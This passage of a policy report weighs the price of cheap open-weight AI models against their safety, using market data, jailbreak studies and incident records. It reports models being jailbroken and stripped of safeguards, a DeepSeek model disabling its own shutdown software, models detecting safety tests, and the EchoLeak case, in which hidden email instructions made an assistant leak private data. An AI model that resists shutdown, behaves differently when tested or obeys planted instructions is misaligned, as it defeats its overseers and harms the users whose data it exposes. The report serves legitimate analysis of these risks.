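Safety work also takes time, during which a rival may release something better. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai postponed the public release of the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. The delay does not seem to have been enough. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but never got past those of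 the protected Claude models. Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, published the study, so independent replication is more important than usual. CAISI separately confirmed that GLM-5.3 was very good at hacking.

### Results change with the test

A buyer who looks up a model may find reports that seem to contradict each other. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with public jailbreaks. But Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cites a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak. Both could be accurate, because CAISI used only 30 known jailbreaks in that test, while criminals can keep trying new ones. They can also leave their criminal purpose out of the request, and CAISI's exploit tasks suggest that GLM-5.2 would then often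 comply.

A change in the instructions can matter more than the choice of model. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, put DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through 34 evaluations. AsiaOne reports that the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests when warned that shutdown was imminent, but in 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. It did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems in several tests. Before relying on either percentage, a buyer would need to know how their own instructions compare with Fangcun's.

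Fangcun also warned that the model often appeared to detect that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the testing company Neo Research found this ability in other Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest, at nearly 80%. Safety tests may therefore overstate the safety of an expensive model at least as much as that of a cheap one.

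### A safe model in English may not be safe in Hausa

CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, for political bias by asking it the same kinds of questions in four languages and comparing its answers with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Its answers matched about 26% of those positions in Chinese, 7% in English and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. Of the four languages, only Arabic is the mother tongue of many Africans or South Asians.

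Safeguards can vary between languages too. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach found that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave harmful help for about half of their requests in Zulu and about 1% in English. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these figures are weak evidence about current models. But they show that a company's safeguards can work well in English and often fail in an African language.

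A single score for many languages can hide such failures. CAISI also reported that Kimi K2 Thinking scored 83% on MMMLU, a set of exam questions in 14 languages, including Swahili, Yoruba, Hindi and Bengali. A model that scored 86% in 13 of the languages and 50% in Yoruba would have the same average. A Yoruba speaker could learn about unreliable answers from the exam only if CAISI published the score for each language. Even then, the scores wouldn't show whether the safeguards worked, because the exam tests knowledge.

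Few buyers could fill this gap themselves. A ministry planning to use a model in rural clinics could hire nurses who speak the local language to write realistic questions and check the answers. A single clinic would struggle to pay for that, and would have to repeat the work whenever the developer changed the model.

### The same model from different sellers

A buyer can't tell from an open-weight model's name exactly what service they will get. Many companies may host the same model, and each chooses its own software, hardware and settings. Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied a marketplace with 29 such hosts in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* and found that hosts of nominally the same model differed in speed, in how much text they accepted at once and in how they handled errors. Hosts may also compress a model to save money, or add their own safety filters.

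The hosts' listed prices varied less than their service did and often stayed close to the developer's own price. Li and colleagues did not measure safety, and their team runs the marketplace. But CAISI, which ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, warns that results could differ on Z.ai's service or another company's, especially for security and safeguards.

Buyers who try to save money may not know which host they are using. A routing service can send each request to whichever suitable host is cheapest. In one comparison by Li and colleagues, this made an Alibaba model 37.8% cheaper than buying from the developer. If the hosts use different filters, the customer's protection can change from one request to the next.

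Large cloud companies don't always check the models they offer. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* quotes documentation in which Microsoft tells customers that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". These models include open-weight Chinese ones, and customers have to assess the risks themselves. A small firm that trusts a model because a well-known company offers it may be relying on a check that the company never did.

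Someone may also have removed the safeguards before the buyer gets the model. UK AISI says this is quick and cheap for open-weight models, and the House Homeland Security Committee estimates that it takes a few thousand dollars of computing for GLM-5.3. The altered model can then go into another product under a new name. MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) reports that UK AISI tested 14 models on long tasks that resembled real crimes. The models gave little practical help with fraud, but "uncensored" open-weight models posed a higher risk than closed models with safeguards. An ordinary user probably wouldn't notice the change, because an altered model can write letters and software as well as before.

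### What developers publish

A careful developer could reassure buyers by publishing its safety test results, but leading Chinese companies rarely do. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine of these companies released between 2021 and September 2026, and found published safety results for 31. Only nine models had results at or before launch, so a buyer on launch day would have had them for about 1% of the models. The companies may have run other tests in private, and the count includes years when models could do much less.

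Published results depend on the tests used. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as US models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, including some that outsiders could not have prepared for, it performed like a model from eight months earlier. These figures measured capability, but a developer that picks its own safety tests could also choose ones that make its model look safer.

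### Certificates and brands

A certificate can help a buyer who has no time to read test reports, if it covers the safety of the model itself. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers how a company runs its AI work, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular model resists attack. Even a badge for the product itself can mislead, as it sometimes did in Erlei and colleagues' experiment.

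Buyers can also rely on a well-known name, but a company with a reputation to protect can still fail. *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2, a cheaper Chinese model, to contain an autonomous cyberattack by OpenAI models.

Anthropic's reputation depends heavily on safety, but in November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, called it "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the critics argue that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They also object to its decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause development unilaterally. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

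In the constitution it published for its models in January 2026, Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming whether or not the company takes part, so the world is better off with safety-focused developers in the lead. Whether that is right depends largely on how rivals would behave if Anthropic slowed down, which neither Anthropic nor its critics can demonstrate.

This dispute is mostly about danger to the whole world, while a shop owner choosing a model wants to know whether an attacker could steal customers' records. Anthropic's models could be among the hardest to hijack even if the company's critics are right about the race. So a self-interested buyer could sensibly pay for the brand, but wouldn't be buying protection against the danger the critics describe.

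### How far to trust government tests

Government tests avoid having a company grade its own product, but governments have products to promote too. The US Commerce Department runs such tests and also wants customers to buy American. When it published the 2025 DeepSeek results, its secretary, Howard Lutnick, said they showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

The US government has also interfered in what CAISI publishes. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* dates the pause to June 2026. CAISI later assessed three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, using US models for comparison.

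CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick that one was ousted after four days and another resigned after three months. He also complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on Chinese censorship. Khanna belongs to the opposition, but his complaint suggests that even a government eager to criticise Chinese models may withhold results that buyers could use.

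Other governments' tests also have gaps. Just Security notes that UK AISI's published work covered only US systems until 2026. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that China is developing a state-led safety benchmark. The Chinese research academy CAICT already runs safety tests. It works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. This gives CAICT access to more models, but relying on companies' cooperation also gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing them.

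Buyers in poorer countries can give more weight to results that go against the tester's interests. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models, and a Beijing group reported that DeepSeek's model sometimes disabled its own shutdown software. Neither had much to gain from its finding, so both findings are more believable than Lutnick's verdict on foreign AI or Anthropic's comparison of its own models with a rival's.

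## What do AI buyers do when a cheaper model arrives?

For most of 2025, AI buyers mostly used closed models, although open-weight models with similar test scores cost about 90% less. In 2026, cheap Chinese models overtook American ones on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Customers there still spend much of their money on expensive models, but companies mostly cite ability, reliability and where their data goes as their reasons, and rarely mention safeguards.

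### A discount most buyers refused

Cheaper models arrive often. The OECD counted 9 language model developers in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, while the number of active models rose from 22 to 453.

Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis (2026), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the price of a given level of ability had fallen about a thousandfold, and that open-weight models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones. A longer working paper with the same title, by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), explains the comparison, which measures ability with an index of eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and similar skills. Among 152 models, open-weight ones cost 85% to 91% less than closed ones with the same score, depending on what else the researchers accounted for. A firm that spends $1,000 a month on a closed model could expect to pay $90 to $150 for an open-weight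 one with the same score.

Most buyers kept using closed models when cheaper open-weight models were available. According to the working paper's introduction, open-weight models consistently accounted for less than 30% of tokens, but in its weekly figures their share rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Part of that fall came from Grok Code Fast 1, a closed model that the US company xAI sold as a cheap option for programmers, so some buyers who chose closed models weren't paying a high price.

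Demirer and colleagues suggest two explanations for the low share. The tests may not measure abilities that matter to buyers, or buyers may value open-weight models less because of weaker brands, privacy worries or a lack of customer support. A safety premium could be part of either explanation, but the data can't show how large a part.

Buyers also used falling prices to get better models rather than to cut their bills. The typical token came from a model scoring 0.30 on the index in January 2025 and from one scoring 0.44 by the end of the year, while the average price per token hardly changed.

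### The reversal in 2026

US companies moved quickly to Chinese models. Quartz, citing CNBC, reports that these models handled 4.5% of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025. From 8 February 2026 they handled more than 30% every week, peaking at 46%.

Other reports give higher figures for July 2026. *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026) puts the share at a record 58% by mid-July. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* cites one estimate of roughly 60% and another of 63% for the first week of July. The share couldn't set a record at 58% after a week at 63%, so the figures are probably based on different averages or different definitions of a US company. All the reports show the share rising from less than a tenth to around half or more in about a year.

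Use of open-weight models as a group rose too. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) puts them at 69.1% of the tokens that OpenRouter attributed to named models in mid-2026.

Figures for all OpenRouter's customers run to November 2026. The table uses the weekly totals in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* and *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, and in Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026). The last column is the total minus the Chinese and US figures.

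| Week in 2026 | All models (trillion tokens) | Chinese models | US models | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 44 |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.7 | 19.0 | 66 |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 | 80 |

The Chinese and US figures cover only the leading models. In November they covered the top nine, six Chinese and three American. The October figures fit the same pattern. The five leading Chinese models used 81.8 trillion tokens that week, leaving only 4.9 trillion of the Chinese total. That is about what one more model near the bottom of the top nine would use, but far too little for all the other Chinese models.

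More than a third of the November tokens therefore belong to smaller models whose country the reports don't give. If none of these models were Chinese, Chinese models had 53% of the total, and if all of them were, they had 91%. The American share was between 9% and 47%. The gap in use between Chinese and American models could be much smaller than the almost sixfold difference between the two published figures.

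The totals also show that American models lost share without losing much use. In the same week of 2025, OpenRouter's customers used 7.18 trillion tokens on all models. A year later, they used more than twice that on the three leading American models alone. Between September and November 2026, the leading Chinese models gained 50 trillion tokens a week while the leading American ones lost less than 3 trillion. The cheap models seem to have grown mostly by attracting work that was new to OpenRouter. Some of that work may still have come at the expense of American developers, because if a firm that used to buy directly from Anthropic joined OpenRouter, its usage would count as new traffic.

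### How strongly do buyers respond to price?

Two studies of OpenRouter seem to conflict on how much price matters. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, a price elasticity of about −0.06. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of −1.11, which corresponds to about 12% more use for a 10% lower price.

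The lower figure comes from comparing different models with each other. Expensive models tend to be better, and better models attract more use, which hides the effect of price. Suppose a strong model costs $2 per million tokens and has 100 customers, while a weak one costs $0.20 and has 115. A line through these two points would suggest that cutting a price by 90% brings in only 15% more customers. But if the strong model's price fell to $0.20, it might take nearly all the weak one's customers. An elasticity of −0.06 therefore shows that price alone is a poor guide to which models people use, not that buyers ignore price.

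Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. When they compared prices across models on the same day, the elasticity was −0.55. When they held the model constant, it roughly doubled to −1.08, and it reached −1.11 when they also accounted for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity. The margin of error is wide, from about −0.7 to −1.5.

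Even −1.11 is a weak response to price for a choice between copies of the same model. If hosts were interchangeable, most customers would go to the cheapest, but hosts differ in speed and reliability, and some customers probably never compare them. OpenRouter also picks the host for customers who don't choose one, partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from its software rather than from buyers.

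Neither estimate shows how many customers would leave a safer model for a less safe one that works equally well, which determines whether sellers can keep charging more for safety. Built-in safeguards barely vary when the same model is compared across hosts, and comparing different models doesn't separate the effect of safety from that of ability.

Demirer and colleagues also measured how use of existing models changed in the 20 days after a new one arrived. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the previous version fell by nearly as much as use of the new one rose. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap and fast but not among the most capable models, use of rival models fell little and total use of the marketplace grew. The Gemini result fits the pattern of late 2026, when buyers used cheap models for additional work rather than to replace expensive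 ones. But 20 days is too short to capture companies that test a model for weeks before switching, and a large new customer could have happened to join at the same time.

### Counting tokens or counting money

A cheap model's share of tokens is much larger than its share of spending. If 53% of tokens cost $0.30 per million and the other 47% cost $3 per million, then out of every 100 million tokens, the cheap ones cost $15.90 and the expensive ones cost $141. The cheap models would account for more than half of the tokens but about 10% of the spending.

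Estimates of spending show a similar gap. Codesota's *Which models do AI agents actually use?* analysed 30 apps that used 35.56 trillion tokens over 30 days, at an estimated cost of $74.6 million. A model from the Chinese company Xiaomi accounted for the most tokens, about 15% of the total, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for the most spending, about a third. Minevich, an investor, writes that Anthropic has about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending, which would make an average Anthropic token about seven times as expensive as an average token from anyone else. Minevich doesn't name the analysis behind these figures, but they are in line with Codesota's.

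Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimates that on 26 August, one service selling Claude models billed $1.73 million for 259 billion tokens, or $6.67 per million. OpenAI's own service billed about $2.55 per million. DeepSeek V4 Flash had a list price of $0.14 per million tokens read. Writing tokens costs more than reading them, so the real gap is smaller than these figures suggest, but still very large.

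OpenRouter is also an unusual place to study buyers. According to Demirer and colleagues, its customers are mostly app developers, a disproportionate share are young companies, and programming makes up nearly half of the use. The figures leave out sales through model developers' own services, most cloud contracts, consumer apps and models that firms run on their own computers. Microsoft's Azure service alone processed about as many tokens in three months of 2025 as OpenRouter did in most of that year. Since OpenRouter exists to make switching easy, its customers probably switch models more often than most buyers do.

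Evidence from ordinary businesses is less dramatic. Ramp tracks business expenses, including what firms spend on AI. Its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, described growth in spending on open-weight models as "marginal but meaningful" in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026). An AI executive at the consultancy PwC told Kulp that clients were very interested in these models, but that he didn't yet see clients using them at scale.

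### How one company switched

Lindy, a San Francisco startup, sells an assistant that manages customers' email and calendars. Its bill from Anthropic was larger than its payroll for more than two dozen employees, according to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*. In June 2026, Lindy's chief executive, Flo Crivello, announced that the company had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek.

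*Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek* (Škvorc, 2026), by one of Lindy's engineers, gives a more detailed account. Lindy moved most of its traffic, but customers could still choose a Claude model. The company replayed real tasks on several Chinese models and on several hosts. The same model scored differently depending on the host, perhaps because some hosts had compressed it. Lindy then rewrote its instructions until DeepSeek's scores roughly matched those of the old system, and tried DeepSeek on a small group of users that included its own staff. For several weeks it tracked the quality of the work and whether customers kept using the product. Costs fell by about 90% on the traffic it moved.

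These tests can reveal quality problems that users notice. An earlier trial of another Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, went well on the replayed tasks but failed with real users, one of whom felt that the assistant had undergone brain surgery overnight. Škvorc doesn't mention testing whether an attacker could hijack the assistant by sending it an email, although US government tests had found an earlier DeepSeek model much easier to hijack than American ones. Lindy may have run such tests without describing them. But a customer whose assistant is easy to hijack has no reason to leave until somebody attacks it, so customer retention is almost no evidence of this kind of safety.

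Crivello thinks the US should ban the Chinese models his own company uses. In *Lindy Teammate*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he objects to Chinese censorship, to developers that copy abilities from American models, and to Chinese models' growing role in the US economy. He uses them anyway because his competitors will: "I can't not adopt these models while they're out there".

His position makes economic sense. A company that refuses to pay a safety premium may still support a rule that makes everyone pay it. Suppose two companies each charge $20 a month for an assistant and spend $10 of it on a model they consider safe. If one switches to a model that costs $1, it can cut its price by $9 without earning less, and customers who can't see the difference will choose the cheaper assistant. The other company then has to switch too. Both might have preferred a law requiring the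 safer model, but neither can afford to be the only one paying for it.

The harms that worry Crivello would also fall mostly on the country, not on Lindy, so his company has almost no reason of its own to pay to prevent them.

### What the remaining premium pays for

Companies that stay with expensive models usually say that the cheap ones aren't good enough. Jon Gordner, who runs the software startup Comment.io, told NPR that saving a few dollars wasn't worth it if his team had to spend weeks fixing a cheaper model's mistakes. Experts cited by NPR and Quartz put Chinese models 6 to 12 months behind the best American ones. Gordner's company is paying for ability and reliability, which benefit it directly.

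The price gap was also smaller for him than list prices suggest, because Anthropic and OpenAI sold monthly subscriptions at a large discount. He expected to look at Chinese models once the discounts ended. Crivello said in July 2026 that the best Chinese models, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, no longer cost dramatically less than Claude, unlike the smaller DeepSeek model that Lindy uses. But Quartz puts GLM-5.2 at about a fifth of the price of Claude Opus 4.8. The saving probably depends on which Claude model a company would otherwise use and how much text it processes repeatedly, since sellers charge less for repeated text.

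Buyers who worry about data don't necessarily choose expensive models. A company can run an open-weight model on its own computers or choose a host in the US, and NPR reports that many do so to keep customers' data in the country. Kulp found that open-weight models were more popular in heavily regulated industries such as finance and healthcare, where firms want to keep control of their data.

Changing a model's host does less to resolve legal and political worries. The US Commerce Department put Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, on a trade blacklist in 2025. A technology executive at the security company Tanium told Kulp that Chinese open-weight models tended to perform better than other open ones, but that she didn't know whether her company wanted to offer them to customers. A company like hers may pay more for an American model to avoid awkward questions, whether or not the model is safer.

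Airbnb shows how sensitive companies can be about using Chinese AI. Its chief executive had praised Alibaba's Qwen model as "fast and cheap", according to NPR. After reports in 2026 that the company had adopted Chinese AI, it told CNBC that it mainly used American models and that its use of Chinese ones was "limited" (Cheng, 2026, *China's cheap AI flood*). The statement shows that Airbnb cares about looking careful, but not how much extra it pays to be careful.

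### Does safety sell to businesses?

Anthropic's sales are the best evidence that buyers might pay more for safer models. The company has built its name on safety, and OpenRouter customers seem to spend more on its models than on any other company's, at several times the average price. Aubakirova and colleagues, who include staff of OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, argue that customers will pay more for a model that is much better or that they trust more. They also found that work on health and finance went to models that cost more than the median of $0.73 per million tokens, which they attribute to demand for accuracy.

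But Anthropic's models are also among the best at programming, the largest use on the marketplace. Aubakirova and colleagues worked from records of prices and use, so they couldn't tell why a customer chose a model. And buyers don't always pay more where mistakes are more serious. Demirer and colleagues report that in late 2025, customers paid an average of $1.40 per million tokens sent for search engine marketing, but only $0.16 for legal work. A marketing team can see within weeks whether its pages attract visitors, while a client may not discover for years that a contract has a flaw, and the client bears much of the loss rather than the firm that drafted it.

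The switching cases also show that some firms ignore safeguards. Lindy switched because of price, and Comment.io switched because of mistakes. Quartz reports that GLM-5.2 spread faster after its release than any other model the software platform Vercel tracked that year, and that the number of customers using it had grown about 80-fold by the end of its first full week. Customers could hardly have done much safety testing in that time. Journalists chose these few companies because they had a story to tell, so the cases can't show how many firms ignore safeguards.

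A choice experiment could separate demand for safety from demand for ability. Researchers would offer managers pairs of models that do the same work but differ in price and in the chance that an attack succeeds. The answers would still be hypothetical, like those of the Nigerians who said they would pay for verified antibiotics. Consultancies' surveys are even weaker evidence if the consultancies only ask managers whether they value trustworthy AI, because managers can say yes without paying anything, and many consultancies sell advice on the subject.

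Insurance could make safer models worth paying for even if managers don't care about safety. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, suggested that insurers could charge a company less for running on Claude than on DeepSeek. Crivello compared a $1,000 bill on DeepSeek with a $50,000 one on Claude for the same work, so an insurer would need to charge him at least $49,000 more for using DeepSeek to make him switch back. He preferred a public body that certifies models, similar to the US aviation regulator, because no company has enough reason to pay to make a model safer for everyone else.

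### Buyers with little money

The trade-off is different for small buyers, because the saving from a cheap model grows with use. Minevich gives list prices of $0.14 per million tokens read for DeepSeek V4 Flash and $5.00 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A firm whose model reads 100 million tokens a year would pay $14 for DeepSeek or $500 for GPT-5.5, so it would save $486 with DeepSeek. The firm in the opening example gained at most $150 a year from a safer model, so it would choose the cheap one even if it fully believed the safety claim and bore the whole loss.

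A firm that uses much less might choose differently. At a difference of $4.86 per million tokens, $150 covers the extra cost of about 31 million tokens a year. If doubts about the claim and shared losses cut the limit to $30, as in that example, it covers about 6 million. A shopkeeper who asks a few questions a day could stay below that, but autonomous software could not, since Lindy's assistant reads 3 to 5 million tokens just to learn the history of a 20-person team. This assumes that the risk doesn't depend on how much the firm uses the model. An assistant that reads more email gives attackers more chances, which would make a safer model worth more to heavy users.

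Few buyers face a choice only between these extremes, because some small American models cost about as little as Chinese ones.

The available spending figures provide little information about the poorest countries. Aubakirova and colleagues divided spending on OpenRouter by continent, using customers' billing addresses. Asia's share rose from about 13% to 31% by late 2025, Europe's stayed between the mid-teens and low twenties, and North America's was mostly below half. If North America had 45%, that would leave between 2% and 9% for Africa, South America and Oceania together. The figures don't separate Singapore from Bangladesh, so Asia's growth may have come largely from its richer countries. English accounted for 83% of tokens. Hindi, Swahili, Hausa and every other language outside the top five shared about 7%, although many people who speak them also write to models in English.

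People who use a free chatbot don't appear in these figures. In Kenya, charging 60 cents for a bed net put off most of the pregnant women who would have taken a free one, so free access may matter more to poor users than any discount. Aubakirova and colleagues saw a similar change when xAI gave a model away through consumer apps. Programming had often made up more than 80% of the model's use, but other subjects grew sharply within weeks. When a careful developer gives its model away, users get its safeguards without paying a premium, much as malaria patients got vetted drugs without paying extra when donors subsidised them. Free access usually comes with limits, however, so a clinic that wants to build a model into its records system will probably have to pay.

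Buyers outside the US also have to consider whether they can keep using an American model. In 2026, the US government imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and dropped them only after a weeks-long confrontation. OpenAI also held back several models under government pressure, and Quartz reports that these events sent many businesses looking for alternatives. A hospital in Nairobi that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can keep using it whatever the US government decides, and it may value that more than a lower risk of attack.

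## Who is harmed by a less safe AI model, and how would anyone know?

When a model fails, the harm may not fall on the person who saved money by choosing it. Wrong advice, leaked data and agents hijacked by attackers mostly hurt buyers and users, while fraud, cyberattacks and help with weapons hurt strangers. People often see the damage without learning that a model contributed to it. Public records of AI incidents rely mostly on English-language news, so they probably miss most of what goes wrong in poorer countries.

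### Who bears the harm

| Harm | Who bears most of it | What people can see | Example from 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | The user, or the user's patients and customers | Usually nothing, unless the result is extreme | Suicides after conversations with chatbots |
| Leaked data | The buyer and the people the data describes | Nothing, until someone uses the data | A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot |
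| Hijacked agent | The buyer | Sometimes an odd email or payment | The same flaw |
| Fraud | Strangers | The loss, but rarely the model | UK AISI's tests, not a real crime |
| Cyberattack | Strangers | The attack, but rarely the model | An attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina |
| Help with weapons | Strangers | An attack, but perhaps not the model | CAISI's tests, not a real attack |

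The most serious cases of harm to users involve suicide. Families have sued chatbot companies, alleging that weak safeguards contributed to the deaths of people who had confided in a chatbot, often over thousands of messages. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) searched a public database for conversations with US users in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. It found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six were individual cases, three were safety tests and three were reports that summarised many conversations. The paper used software to estimate that the 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, so the six individual cases are a tiny share of the total.

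The Copilot flaw, known as EchoLeak, combined a data leak with a hijacked agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how it worked. An attacker sent an email containing hidden instructions to someone who used Microsoft's AI assistant. When the assistant read the email, it followed the instructions and revealed private information, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. No theft using EchoLeak has been documented, but it shows that a product from a large, well-known company can have such a flaw too.

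UK AISI's and CAISI's test results on fraud and weapons show what models will do when a tester asks, but they don't document actual crimes. Fraud is especially hard to trace to a model because someone who loses money to a well-written message usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it.

### What attackers use

There is better evidence on cyberattacks. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that attackers had paired automated tools, designed by security teams for testing defences, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets software use a model, and an illegal reseller sells that access without permission. The resold model may be an expensive closed one.

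Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described one such attack, on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and asked the model to find a way in, but didn't say how. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send commands to a database. Loui said many groups use older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. If a model refuses, the attacker can start a new session and try again.

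The NCSC's finding shows that cheap open models are good enough for real attacks. It doesn't show that an honest firm using one is more likely to be attacked, or that its choice helps attackers. Criminals could still download the open weights even if every honest buyer switched to an expensive model. Governments may have good reasons to worry about the release of those weights, but that doesn't give a firm a reason to pay more for its own model.

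The finding also doesn't show how many attacks better safeguards would have prevented. Johnson's report doesn't separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access, and neither does Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Martin names six of the attack tools, but not the models attackers ran them with. The most prominent was Artex, which attackers reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October 2026.

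According to the NCSC, attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. A small firm with $150 to spend may therefore protect itself better by fixing its website than by buying a safer model. But fixing the website won't stop an attacker from hijacking the firm's AI agent through an email.

Expensive models can also endanger people who don't use them. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta gained access to real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. Because these incidents happened during testing, they are weak evidence of how often the models cause such harm when customers use them.

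### Errors that look like ordinary answers

A wrong answer to an everyday question is much easier to miss than a cyberattack. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI services with questions that voters commonly type into Google. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example by making her miss a deadline. More than half of the wrong or outdated answers would therefore probably do no practical harm.

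Claude gave the worst results, despite Anthropic's reputation for safety. It was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that part of the test used the interface for software developers, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on Claude's website.

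Anthropic's explanation would not reassure a clinic that wants to build Claude into its records system, because the clinic would use the same interface and might lack the same safeguards. If the nonprofit is right, the website's safeguards made little difference to these answers. A company can be very careful about cyberattacks and weapons and still sell a model that gives the wrong registration deadline.

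Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude's website and apps on Election Day were about elections or voting. Most of these users wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. Anthropic says its safeguards pointed people to reliable sources. The nonprofit counted wrong answers rather than lost votes, so its count can't show how many people acted on a mistake.

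Some people harmed by a model's wrong answer would find out that it was wrong, but they might not blame the model. States United's *AI and Elections* warns that a voter who relies on a wrong answer can miss a deadline, submit an incomplete application or go to the wrong polling place. A voter at the wrong polling place discovers the mistake immediately, but one who misses a deadline may think she misread the rules. A patient who follows bad medical advice and gets worse may never learn that the advice was bad.

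Users can't rely on the appearance of a chatbot's answer to judge whether it is accurate. The research group Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on subjects such as politics and healthcare. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). News Times' *chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of us midterms* (2026) adds that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to hide errors.

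Innovating for the Public Good found a clear factual error in only 5.1% of its answers across all question types. The 5.1% and 36% figures are too far apart for either to be treated as a general error rate. The two groups asked different questions and probably had different standards for what counted as an error.

Language also made a difference in the nonprofit's test. The services refused, returned an error or gave no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Users can see a refusal and look elsewhere, but they have no such warning when a fluent answer is wrong.

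### How an incident reaches a database

The AI Incident Database relies mainly on volunteers, who send in news articles and other documents for human editors to check. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026, it held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors sent in stories they happened to read.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger monitor that collects news automatically and uses language models to sort it. It listed 9,218 incidents, plus 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm. The monitor may count one event more than once if articles about it appear more than four days apart, so its total can grow when journalists keep returning to a story.

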